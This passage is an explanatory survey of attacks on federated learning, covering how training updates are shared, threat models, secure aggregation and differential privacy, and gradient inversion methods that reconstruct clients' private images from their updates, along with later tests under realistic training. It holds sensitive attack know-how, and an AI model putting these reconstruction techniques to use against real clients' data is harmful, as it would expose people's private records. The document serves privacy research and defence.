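# Attacks on federated learning across images, text and tables: gradient leakage and malicious clients

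## How federated learning shares updates and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A server sends the current model to a group of participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own records and returns only the resulting change to the model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm. By the time *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the field, Google was using the method in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple was using it in iOS 13.

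Participants are usually called *clients*, and what they send back to the server are called *updates*. Keeping the records with the clients limits what the server receives. But clients compute their updates from those records, and an update can carry enough information to reconstruct some of them, which is why Avent and colleagues find no formal guarantee of privacy in the basic method. The server also cannot inspect a client's data, which makes it hard to detect when a client deliberately sends a harmful update.

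### One training round

Each training round begins when the server picks clients. Phones typically qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends the chosen clients a training program and the model's current parameters, the numbers that determine what the model outputs. Each client runs the program on its own data and returns an update. The server combines the updates, often leaving out late ones once enough clients have reported, and applies the result to the shared model.

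The simplest update is a gradient. Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and the gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. A client computes it over a batch, meaning a group of examples whose gradients it averages. In the protocol FedSGD each client returns one such gradient, and the server takes one step against the weighted average:

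wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

wₜ is the parameters in round t, gₖ is client k's gradient, nₖ is the number of examples client k has, n is the total number of examples across all clients in the round, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

FedAvg, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, gives the clients more to do. Each one takes several steps of its own, w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ℓ is the loss and b is a fresh batch of its data each time. It ends with its own parameters wₖ, and the server averages the results:

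wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) (wₖ − wₜ)

The second form shows that a client need only send its net change, wₖ − wₜ.

Suppose three clinics want to predict how many days a patient will stay. Their model has a single parameter, w, which is its prediction for every patient. The loss is half the squared error, so a clinic's gradient is w minus the mean stay of its patients. The server starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5.

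| Clinic | Stays (days) | Gradient at w = 0 | Net change after two local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10 | +7.5 |
| 2 | 4, 6 | −5 | +3.75 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | −2 | +1.5 |

Under FedSGD, the weighted average gradient is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−5) + 0.7 × (−2) = −3.4, and w moves to 1.7. Under FedAvg with two local steps, the weighted average change is 2.55, so one round brings the model closer to the true overall mean of 3.4 days than FedSGD does.

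Clinic 1 has a single patient, so its gradient reveals that patient's length of stay. The server sent out 0 and got back −10, so the stay was ten days. Clinic 2's gradient reveals the average stay of five days, but not the individual stays of 4 and 6 days. This offers little reassurance for real models, which return far more than one number. The larger digit-recognition network that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 parameters, while each image in MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset they used, has 784 pixels. One gradient from that network therefore contains about two thousand numbers per pixel of a single image. Many of these numbers are redundant, but averaging over a small batch clearly need not hide the individual images.

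In the clinics' example, the server can also undo FedAvg because it knows the learning rate and the number of steps, and 7.5/0.75 is again 10. This is harder with a neural network because each local step starts from the weights the previous step produced, and the server sees only the weights before the first step and after the last.

McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to reduce communication. In their experiment, each client held 600 digit images and made five passes over them in batches of 10, which amounts to 300 local steps per round. Their network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds, while FedSGD needed 626. *Hear No Evil* (2025) points out that early work on reconstructing data from updates concentrated on FedSGD. An attack's success against one gradient does not establish how well it would work against an update produced by 300 steps.

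### Phones, institutions and uneven data

The 20-round result used data that the experimenters had shuffled and divided evenly among the clients. Real clients' data are less uniform. One person types mostly about football and another mostly about work, and some type a hundred times as much as others. To test an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted the digits by label before dividing them, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. The same FedAvg settings then needed 229 rounds. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues warn that uneven data also help attackers manipulate the model or infer whether a particular record was in the training data. A malicious update is harder to spot when honest clients' updates already differ widely.

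Federated learning has two main settings, *cross-device* and *cross-silo*. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that there can be up to ten billion of them, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in any one round. A given phone will probably join only once in a training task, and 5% or more of those that start a round drop out of it. The cross-silo setting typically has 2 to 100 clients, each an organisation with a known identity that can take part in every round. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) describes medical records as the classic case, because there are many patients in total but their records are spread over health systems that cannot easily pool them. In *Applying federated learning for prediction of 1-year mortality in colorectal cancer*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues trained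 one logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on Danish and Norwegian registry data.

The two formulas above apply to horizontal federated learning, in which all clients record the same features about different people. A bank and a telephone company that record different features about the same customers need vertical federated learning, in which the parties exchange intermediate results of the computation instead of whole-model updates.

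### Four attackers

What an attacker can do depends on where it sits and whether it keeps to the protocol.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it controls | Attacks it can mount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive server | The updates and the shared model | Nothing outside the protocol | Reconstructing clients' data from their updates |
| Active server | The same | The model it sends out, which may differ from client to client | Reconstruction with a model altered so that updates reveal more |
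| Curious client | The shared model in the rounds it joins, and its own data | Nothing outside the protocol | Inferring other clients' data from changes in the shared model |
| Malicious client | The same as a curious client | Its own training data and update | Lowering the model's accuracy, planting hidden behaviour, or steering the model so that other clients' data leak |

The passive server, which many papers call honest-but-curious, is the mildest of these and the one that most privacy research assumes. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) defines it strictly as a server that may analyse whatever it legitimately receives but may not change the model, the loss function or the training procedure. Its main attack is gradient inversion, which reconstructs training examples from an update. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo,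 Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that adjust dummy data until its gradient matches the real one from attacks that use an image generator. The latter usually require extra resources, such as a pretrained generator or a similar dataset.

An active server can attack more effectively by changing the model's architecture or parameters before sending it out. It can also send different parameters to different clients and exploit the differences between their replies, an attack that *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) includes in its threat model. Researchers disagree about how serious the threat from an active server is. Guo and colleagues consider its attacks effective but easy to detect. *Hear No Evil* goes further, arguing that a statistical check of the received parameters before training begins removes the serious threat. That argument holds only if clients run the check. In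 the standard cross-device round, a phone downloads its training program from the same server that sends the model, so the check would have to come from code that the server does not supply.

A curious client sees only the shared model before and after a round, not the other clients' updates. When thousands of clients take part, the change in the model combines all their updates, but when there are only two, either client can subtract its own update and recover the other's, if it knows the learning rate and how the updates were weighted. A client can therefore learn much more about another's update in a cross-silo federation of two registries than in a keyboard model trained across a million phones.

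*Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two methods a malicious client can use. In data poisoning, the client trains on corrupted examples, such as ones with swapped labels. In model poisoning, it tampers with the update itself, for instance by reversing the gradient's sign. The goal can be to lower accuracy in general, which is called untargeted poisoning or a Byzantine attack, or to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. For any such attack, one needs to know what share of the clients the attacker controls, whether they coordinate, and whether they know the rule the server uses to combine updates.

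### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates, and secure aggregation uses cryptography to give it only that sum. In the protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

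In the clinic example, the server needs the total of 10, 10 and 14 to compute the weighted average. These are the clinics' gradients multiplied by their patient counts, with the minus signs dropped. All arithmetic wraps around at 100. Clinics 1 and 2 agree on the number 37, clinics 1 and 3 on 55, and clinics 2 and 3 on 71. In each pair, the lower-numbered clinic adds the number and the other subtracts it. Clinic 1 sends 10 + 37 + 55, which wraps to 2. Clinic 2 sends 10 − 37 + 71 = 44, and clinic 3 sends 14 − 55 − 71, which wraps to 88. Each message looks random by itself, but the three add up to 134, which wraps to the correct total of 34.

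The masks no longer all cancel if a client loses its connection before sending its update. If clinic 3 drops out, for example, the server gets 46 instead of 20, because two masks are left without the ones that would cancel them. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every client split its masks into pieces and give them to the other clients beforehand, so that enough of the remaining clients can rebuild the masks of one that dropped out. But a server could then falsely report a client as missing and collect the pieces that unmask its update. To prevent this, each client adds a second, personal mask to its update. For each client, the server may ask for the pieces of either the pairwise masks or the personal mask, and an honest client never reveals both. Against a passive server, rebuilding a mask must require pieces from more than half of the clients. This threshold rises to two thirds if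 the server may lie about dropouts, and to four fifths if it can also read some clients' memory.

Secure aggregation protects clients against only a limited amount of collusion. For example, *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) requires that the server learn nothing about an individual gradient beyond what the sum reveals, even if up to T clients collude with it. If the server knows every update except one honest client's, no protocol can hide that update, because the server can subtract the others from the sum.

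Differential privacy limits what the released result can reveal, whoever looks at it. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much including one person's data can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0.1, no outcome becomes more than about 11% more likely. At ε = 1, the probability can rise by a factor of up to 2.7, and at ε = 4.6 by a factor of up to about 100. Delta is a small allowance for this limit to fail. Smaller values of epsilon and delta mean stronger protection. The ε reported for a training run is an upper bound on the privacy loss, and *Beyond Membership* (2025) notes that this bound is not always tight.

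The standard method comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016). It first clips each example's gradient, shrinking it to length C if its length (norm) exceeds that bound. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ sets the strength of the protection. Clipping ensures that no example can move the sum by more than C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a movement of that size.

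This protects single examples, but one phone may hold thousands that mention the same secret. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) therefore clipped each client's entire FedAvg update, which protects everything a user contributed. With C = 3, the clinics' changes of 7.5, 3.75 and 1.5 become 3, 3 and 1.5, which sum to 7.5. At σ = 1, the noise added to that sum has a standard deviation of 3. With 5,000 clients, the same noise would barely affect the average, which is one reason differential privacy suits phones better than small groups of hospitals.

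The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it, the published model is protected, but the server has already seen what each client sent. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the exact sum. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) uses secure aggregation and then has the server add noise, and it states that it trusts the server to do so. Clients who do not trust the server can each add noise before sending. If each client adds enough noise to protect its own data alone, this lowers accuracy considerably. With secure aggregation, each client can add less, because the noise adds up to the required amount in the sum.

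### What counts as a reconstruction

Attackers face different problems with images, text and tables, and researchers score the results differently for each. All the scores below compare a reconstruction with the original data, which a real attacker would not have. A batch's gradient does not reveal the order of its examples, so evaluators usually pair each reconstruction with the original it most resembles.

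Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker can improve a guessed image through small adjustments, and a face is still recognisable if every pixel is slightly too bright. The most common score for a reconstructed image is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. A root-mean-square error of a tenth of the brightness range gives 20 decibels, and a hundredth gives 40. PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, so a legible image can score poorly if it is shifted slightly. The structural similarity index, SSIM, instead compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.

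Text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Because tokens are discrete, an attacker cannot gradually change "two" into "four", and a small error may reverse the meaning. But discreteness can also make leakage trivial. Many language models keep separate parameters for each word in the vocabulary, and Bonawitz and colleagues observe that the non-zero entries in that part of a gradient reveal which words a user typed. The attacker then has to put those words in order.

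BLEU measures the share of the reconstruction's short word sequences, usually one to four words long, that occur in the original, and penalizes reconstructions shorter than the original. ROUGE originally measured the share of the original's words (ROUGE-1) or word pairs (ROUGE-2) that occur in the reconstruction, though many papers now report a score that combines it with the reverse share. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so a high score alone may mean only that the attacker recovered the right words. Exact match counts only sequences with every token right. If the original reads "the patient has stage two cancer" and the attacker recovers "four" instead of "two" but gets the rest right, ROUGE-1 is 0.83, ROUGE-2 is 0.6 and exact match is zero.

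A table row mixes numbers such as age or income with categories such as occupation. Software commonly encodes a category as a list of zeros with a single 1, so an attacker who recovers 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in those positions has to guess the category. The attacker also can't check the result by eye, because a wrong row (47, married, electrician) looks as plausible as the right one, whereas a failed image reconstruction looks like static.

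Per-column accuracy is the share of cells that an attack gets right, counting numbers as right if they fall within a stated tolerance. It needs a baseline because if 95% of patients are non-smokers, guessing "non-smoker" every time scores 95% without any attack. The share of rows recovered exactly is a much stricter measure. If an attack gets each of ten columns right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 35% of rows are entirely correct. For any of the three data types, a paper may also report a recovery rate, which is the share of a batch's examples that the attack reconstructs. This rate means little unless the paper states which score and threshold it used to define success.

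## Reconstructing images by matching gradients

A server that receives a client's gradient also has the model that produced it, so it can compute the gradient that any guessed image would produce. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes an attack that uses this to keep changing a guess until its gradient equals the one the client sent. The attacker is a passive server that sees one client's FedSGD gradient and needs no data of its own.

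### Adjusting a guess until its gradient matches

The attacker fills a dummy image x′ and a dummy label y′ with random numbers, runs them through the shared model, and computes their gradient. It then measures the squared distance between that gradient and the observed one, g:

D(x′, y′) = ‖∇ℓ(w; x′, y′) − g‖²

The attacker keeps the parameters w fixed, unlike in ordinary training, and instead adjusts the pixels and the label, moving each in the direction that lowers D until D is close to zero. A label is a category with no in-between values, so Zhu and colleagues gave each class an adjustable score and converted the scores into probabilities.

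A model with two parameters is small enough to attack by hand. Let f(x) = w·x with w = (1, 0), so that the output is x₁, and let the target be 0 and the loss f²/2. The gradient is the output times the input, x₁(x₁, x₂). Suppose the client sends (4, 6). The first entry gives x₁² = 4, so x₁ is 2 or −2, and the second entry then makes x₂ 3 or −3. The private example is therefore (2, 3) or (−2, −3), which produce the same gradient. If the attacker knows that the inputs are pixel brightnesses, which cannot be negative, only (2, 3) remains.

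Gradient matching finds the same answers without algebra. If the attacker first guesses (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1) and D is 3² + 5² = 34. The attacker then follows the slope of D downward, which raises both inputs. A step of size 0.01 leads to (1.22, 1.10), where D is 28, and further small steps lead to (2, 3). Starting from (−1, −1) leads to (−2, −3) instead.

Since D already contains a gradient, following its slope requires second derivatives of the loss. ReLU, the usual activation function in image networks, consists of two straight pieces and so has no useful second derivative. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with the smooth sigmoid function. They also removed the strides, the steps by which some layers skip over pixels, and left the weights at their random starting values. They reconstructed handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces from a 56-layer network altered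 in this way. The mean squared error was below 0.03, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, while the earlier attack they compared against had errors above 0.2 on all four datasets.

### Why batches are harder

Now let the client average the gradients of two examples, a and b, and again send (4, 6). The attacker knows only that

a₁² + b₁² = 8 and a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ = 12

These are two equations in four unknowns. Two copies of (2, 3) satisfy them, and so do (2, 1) and (2, 5). Another solution is a = (2√2, 3√2) and b = (0, b₂), where b₂ can be any number. The model's output for that b equals the target, so b contributes nothing to the gradient and no attack could recover b₂.

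A real network's gradient contains far more numbers than a small batch has pixels, but many of those numbers give overlapping information about the pixels. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier proof that two different inputs can have identical gradients even in a large model. Averaging the gradients over a batch also removes the order of the examples. A batch of eight therefore has 40,320 equally good arrangements, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that this was why their search converged so slowly when they adjusted a whole batch at once. Adjusting one example at a time helped, but their attack still worked only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64×64 pixels. Secure aggregation makes the attacker's task harder in the same way, because the sum of several clients' gradients resembles the gradient of one larger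 batch.

Guo and colleagues later derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of pixel values. Their proof assumes that D has a single minimum, which is untrue even of the two-parameter model above, so the bound is better read as a description of the trend in their experiments than as a guarantee. They also found that images are harder to reconstruct when they share a label. For four images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, the reconstruction scored 22.0 dB when all the labels differed and 14.0 dB when they were all the same. Images of one class tend to produce similar gradients, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

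### Reading the label from the last layer

The joint search for pixels and label often produced the wrong label, which then spoiled the image. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the attacker can read the label directly for classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. For each class i, the derivative of the loss with respect to the class's output score is pᵢ − 1 if i is the true class and pᵢ otherwise, where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to it. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the true class has a negative derivative.

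The server receives the gradient of the last layer's weights rather than these derivatives. This gradient has one row per class, equal to the class's derivative times the layer's inputs. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to three classes, the first is correct, and the layer's inputs are (1, 2). The rows are then (−0.8, −1.6), (0.5, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.6). The inputs to this layer are never negative after a ReLU or sigmoid, so the row with negative entries corresponds to the correct label.

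Across 1,000 runs per dataset on 32×32 images, this rule always found the correct label. The joint search found it for 89.9% of digits, 83.3% of CIFAR-100 photographs and 79.1% of faces in the LFW dataset. Each LFW class is one person, so the label alone reveals who is in the photograph. Knowing the label also speeds up the search for pixels. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a face took 90 iterations instead of 200. The rule applies only to the gradient of a single example, because in a batch the positive entries from other examples can cancel the negative ones.

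### Matching direction instead of distance

Neither attack had dealt with the deep, trained ReLU networks that people actually use. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, kept the passive server and took the label as known, but changed what the attacker minimises:

1 − ⟨∇ℓ(w; x′, y), g⟩ / (‖∇ℓ(w; x′, y)‖ · ‖g‖) + α · TV(x′)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the first part of the objective is zero when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. Gradients shrink as a model is trained, and Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction carries information about the example's content. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which penalises speckled images. The constant α sets the weight of this penalty.

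Ignoring the gradient's length discards information about the input. In the two-parameter model, every point on the line x₂ = 1.5x₁ except the origin has a gradient pointing along (4, 6), so the attacker would learn only the ratio of the inputs. Deep networks are not linear, and scaling an image up or down generally changes the gradient's direction as well as its length.

Geiping and colleagues also replaced L-BFGS, the optimiser Zhu and colleagues had used, with Adam, a standard optimiser in deep learning, and gave Adam only the sign of each pixel's slope. L-BFGS estimates curvature from successive slopes and works poorly with ReLU's abrupt changes in slope. The scores below are average PSNRs in decibels for single CIFAR-10 images.

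| Network | Squared distance with L-BFGS | Cosine, smoothness penalty and Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
| Small sigmoid network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The older method was almost perfect on the kind of network Zhu and colleagues had chosen, but useless on a trained ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier. To find out which of their changes mattered, Geiping and colleagues removed them one at a time on another trained ResNet, using ten images. The full attack scored 20.1 dB. Going back to squared distance reduced the score to 15.1 dB, and going back to L-BFGS reduced it to 5.1 dB, but removing the smoothness penalty lowered it by only 0.2 dB.

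The attack also reconstructed single photographs from ImageNet, a much more varied collection with 1,000 classes, through a trained 152-layer network. Two pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan was almost unusable. Some reconstructions showed an animal twice or in the wrong place. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image, which leaves the gradient with less information about where an object was.

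They then averaged the gradients of a batch of 100 CIFAR-100 images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed what was in the picture, so the larger batch did not protect every image. They could also reconstruct a single image after 100 local training steps on it. That experiment used an untrained network, however, and later tests under realistic training were less favourable to the attacker.

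### Batch statistics and repeated attempts

Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) introduced GradInversion in *See through Gradients*. It was the first attack to reconstruct images from ImageNet batches of more than one image. They used the gradients of a pretrained 50-layer ResNet to attack batches of 8 to 48 images at 224×224 pixels.

Yin and colleagues began by extending label recovery to batches. They took the most negative entry in each class's row of the last-layer gradient and picked the classes with the lowest values. Summing each row would have been a more obvious extension of the earlier rule, but it lets positive entries offset negative ones. On ImageNet's validation images, their method recovered 99.5% of labels at batch size 8 and 98.2% at 64, compared with 96.1% and 82.3% for summing. It assumes that no label occurs twice in a batch, which is reasonable for small random batches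 from 1,000 classes but would fail for clients like those in McMahan and colleagues' work who held only two of the ten digits.

The next addition exploits batch normalisation, a component of many image networks that rescales each layer's activations by their mean and variance over the batch. Some distributed training systems send these statistics to the server along with the gradient. The attacker can then penalise any guess whose own statistics differ:

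R(x′) = Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(x′) − μₗ‖ + ‖σₗ²(x′) − σₗ²‖ )

Here μₗ and σₗ² are the mean and variance that the client reports at layer l, and μₗ(x′) and σₗ²(x′) are those of the guessed batch. The reported values are in effect extra equations about the same unknown images.

Yin and colleagues also noticed that searches from different random starts tended to find the right object in slightly different positions. So they ran eight searches together, aligned the results, averaged them, and pulled each search towards the average.

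On a batch of eight, random noise scored 10.0 dB and gradient matching alone 10.8 dB. Penalties for unrealistic images, including the one on batch statistics, raised this to 12.1 dB, and the coordinated searches raised it to 12.9 dB. But these results used the exact statistics of the client's batch. With the averages stored in the network instead, the full GradInversion attack scored 11.2 dB. Yin and colleagues measured 11.7 dB for the method of Geiping and colleagues, which they had given the correct labels. GradInversion still did better on LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them. Much of the gain in pixel accuracy depended on the client revealing more than its gradient, and Jeon and colleagues note that not every federated system collects these statistics.

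For larger batches, Yin and colleagues checked whether each reconstruction was closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset, again judged by a network's features. At batch size 48, this was true for about 28% of 240 test images. The share nearly doubled when they built batches from the images with the largest gradient in each class. This fits the two-parameter model, in which an example it already predicted perfectly added nothing to the gradient.

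### Image generators as priors

The attacks described so far search among all possible arrays of pixels, nearly all of which look like static. Jeon and colleagues restricted the search with a generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. The attacker adjusts the code z until the gradient of the generated image G(z) matches the observed one. The code for StyleGAN, a well-known generator, has 8,192 numbers, while a colour image of 256×256 pixels has 196,608.

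Because no generator can produce every photograph exactly, Jeon and colleagues added a second stage, in which the attacker holds the code fixed and adjusts the generator's weights separately for each image. They tested the attack on batches of four ImageNet images, reduced to 64×64 pixels, with an untrained 18-layer ResNet. Searching pixels directly scored 13.8 dB, searching codes 14.3 dB, and both stages together 15.6 dB. Adding exact batch statistics raised the score to 16.3 dB. With the generator, the attack did about as well on batches of 32 as the direct search did on batches of four.

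The generator also weakened defences that had worked in 2019. Zhu and colleagues had recommended pruning, in which clients set the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. Pruning more than 20% of entries stopped their attack, and other researchers had shown that clients could prune over 99% without losing accuracy. Jeon and colleagues used the generator to reconstruct images from the remaining 1% about as well as the direct search did from the whole gradient. Adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 had also stopped the original attack, but it cut the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 45.3%.

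Even that amount of noise was not always enough. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to map gradients directly to images. The attacker computes gradients for its own similar images, applies the clients' defence to them, and trains on the resulting pairs. With the same noise variance on CIFAR-10, the mean squared error was as low as 0.012, while the older attacks had errors near or above 0.1. Without a defence, the generator method of Jeon and colleagues still worked best. The attacker in *Learning To Invert* had favourable conditions, since its images came from the same dataset as the clients'.

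The attack works much less well with the wrong generator. When Jeon and colleagues tried to reconstruct faces with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the search over codes failed completely. They showed that a server without suitable images could instead train a generator on the gradients, using four rounds of updates from 200 clients. They demonstrated this only for faces of 32×32 pixels.

A convincing picture may also depend little on the gradient. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) presented an attack that adjusts only the latent code and reported high-fidelity images from gradients that clients had deliberately degraded. When Guo and colleagues repeated this attack with random noise in place of the gradient, it still produced plausible images of the right class as long as they supplied the correct label. Given the label "owl", the generator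 can produce a picture of an owl, but it is not the client's photograph. Any reconstruction from a generator should therefore be compared with the same generator's output without the gradient. *GIFD* (2023) aimed for closer matches by also adjusting the generator's intermediate layers, which gave better results on images unlike those the generator was trained on.

Since 2025, researchers have largely turned to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *GUIDE* (2025) uses one to clean up the guess during gradient matching, and criticises an earlier diffusion attack for being tested only on single images. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) uses a related type of generator in a similar way, and also estimates intermediate gradients from a FedAvg update. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional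 Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning a diffusion model for the attack takes a lot of computation and requires knowing what the target data look like.

In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) narrow the search without a generator. In a fully connected layer, where every input feeds every output, the weight gradient is a combination of the layer's inputs. This limits which inputs are possible, and enforcing the limit improved reconstructions in some settings. They also found that the attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size, since a moderate overestimate generally did no harm and sometimes helped.

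Batch size remains the main obstacle to all these searches. According to *ARES* (2026), gradient matching often gives good results only for small batches and fairly simple datasets. This limit comes from the search, and gradients can leak more than it finds. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recover much larger batches exactly by solving for the inputs in closed form.

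### Why images suit this attack

Gradient matching relies on small adjustments, which can be made to pixels but not to words. Zhu and colleagues therefore recovered sentences from BERT, a language model, by adjusting the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model and then looking up the nearest real word for each list. Wu and colleagues judge the search considerably more complex for text than for images.

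Neighbouring pixels in natural images also usually have similar values, so a smoothness penalty can help choose between candidates that match the gradient equally well. In the two-example batch above, the penalty would favour two copies of (2, 3) over the pair (2, 1) and (2, 5), even if the client held the latter. The smoothness assumption holds for photographs often enough to be useful, but it doesn't suit a table of patients, because there is no reason for a patient's age to resemble the income in the next column. Geiping and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may also be especially exposed because the networks are large and a single user may own comparatively few images.

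A reconstructed image can have large pixel errors and still reveal its subject. GradInversion's reconstructions from batches of eight reached 12.9 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 23% of the brightness range, yet they showed detailed content from the individual photographs. The same relative error in a patient's age, recorded on a scale from 0 to 100, would be 23 years.

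## Tests of image reconstruction under realistic training

Most of the reconstructions described so far came from a single gradient, computed on a handful of images. At the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, two teams reported tests under conditions closer to real federated training and reached opposite conclusions. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, called image reconstruction "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, reported that a better search still recovers clients' images in realistic settings. The teams' conclusions differ more than their measurements, largely because they defined a successful reconstruction differently.

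### Hidden help in the early attacks

The first doubts about the attacks concerned what the attacker knew. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, examined the code behind the cosine-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues. The code gave the attacker the labels and the exact batch-normalisation statistics of the private batch, neither of which a client needs to send. Huang and colleagues then made the attacker estimate the statistics from its own reconstructed images, guided by averages over all the training data. The reconstructions of sixteen CIFAR-10 images lost some detail, and the reconstruction of a single ImageNet photograph became unrecognisable. Removing the labels also made the reconstructions worse, and the rules for inferring labels cannot replace them when several images share a label.

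Batch statistics complicate reconstruction even when the client sends them. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that earlier tests had frozen these statistics, whereas ordinary training updates them with every batch. After each batch, a layer's new running mean is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the batch's own mean. If the server sends out a running mean of 5 and gets back 5.2 after one batch, that batch's mean was 7, because 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 5.2. After two batches, the returned value depends on two unknown means, so the server cannot solve for either.

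Hatamizadeh and colleagues designed an attack for this situation that estimates the changing statistics and penalises guesses that do not match them. It starts from a typical image of the right kind, such as a chest X-ray, instead of random pixels. They report recovering images from updates that covered a whole pass through the data, for clients they call "high-risk". The estimates get worse as the client takes more steps.

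In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) tested nine published attacks on clients running FedAvg. With 100 clients, each trained on 80% of its roughly 500 CIFAR images in batches of ten, for about 40 local steps. The attack by Geiping and colleagues produced a few vaguely recognisable pictures in this setting. With ten clients and about 400 steps each, the same attack produced only blocks of colour. They concluded that no existing attack works against FedAvg unless the attacker breaks the protocol or alters the model.

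In one exception, a passive attack designed for FedAvg recovered clear pictures when Zhu, Huang and Xie divided the data among 1,000 clients, with about 50 images each, and used a network with a single hidden layer. They dismissed this result because such a network reached only 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86% for an 18-layer ResNet. Still, it suggests that clients with little data are much more exposed than the paper's main conclusion implies.

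### Two studies with opposite verdicts

Du and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both studied a passive server. Their tests of local training differed in almost everything else.

| | Du and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Existing searches, over pixels or with a generator | FedLeak, a new search over pixels |
| Model | 18-layer ResNet, untrained | 10-layer ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet |
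| Images | CIFAR photographs, 32×32 | Microscope images of lung and colon tissue, 224×224 |
| Batch size | 4 or 8 | 16 |
| Local steps | 1 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| LPIPS at the most steps | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.34 |
| What counts as success | LPIPS below 0.1 | Volunteers see strong overlap with the original |

LPIPS is zero for identical images and rises as they diverge. In one test by Du and colleagues, the client trained repeatedly on the same four CIFAR-10 images. The search over pixels scored 0.019 after one training step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. The search with a generator scored worse after one step, at 0.075, but was still just under the limit after two, at 0.095. When the client used a fresh batch at every step, both searches were over the limit by ten steps, and knowing the client's batch size made almost no difference.

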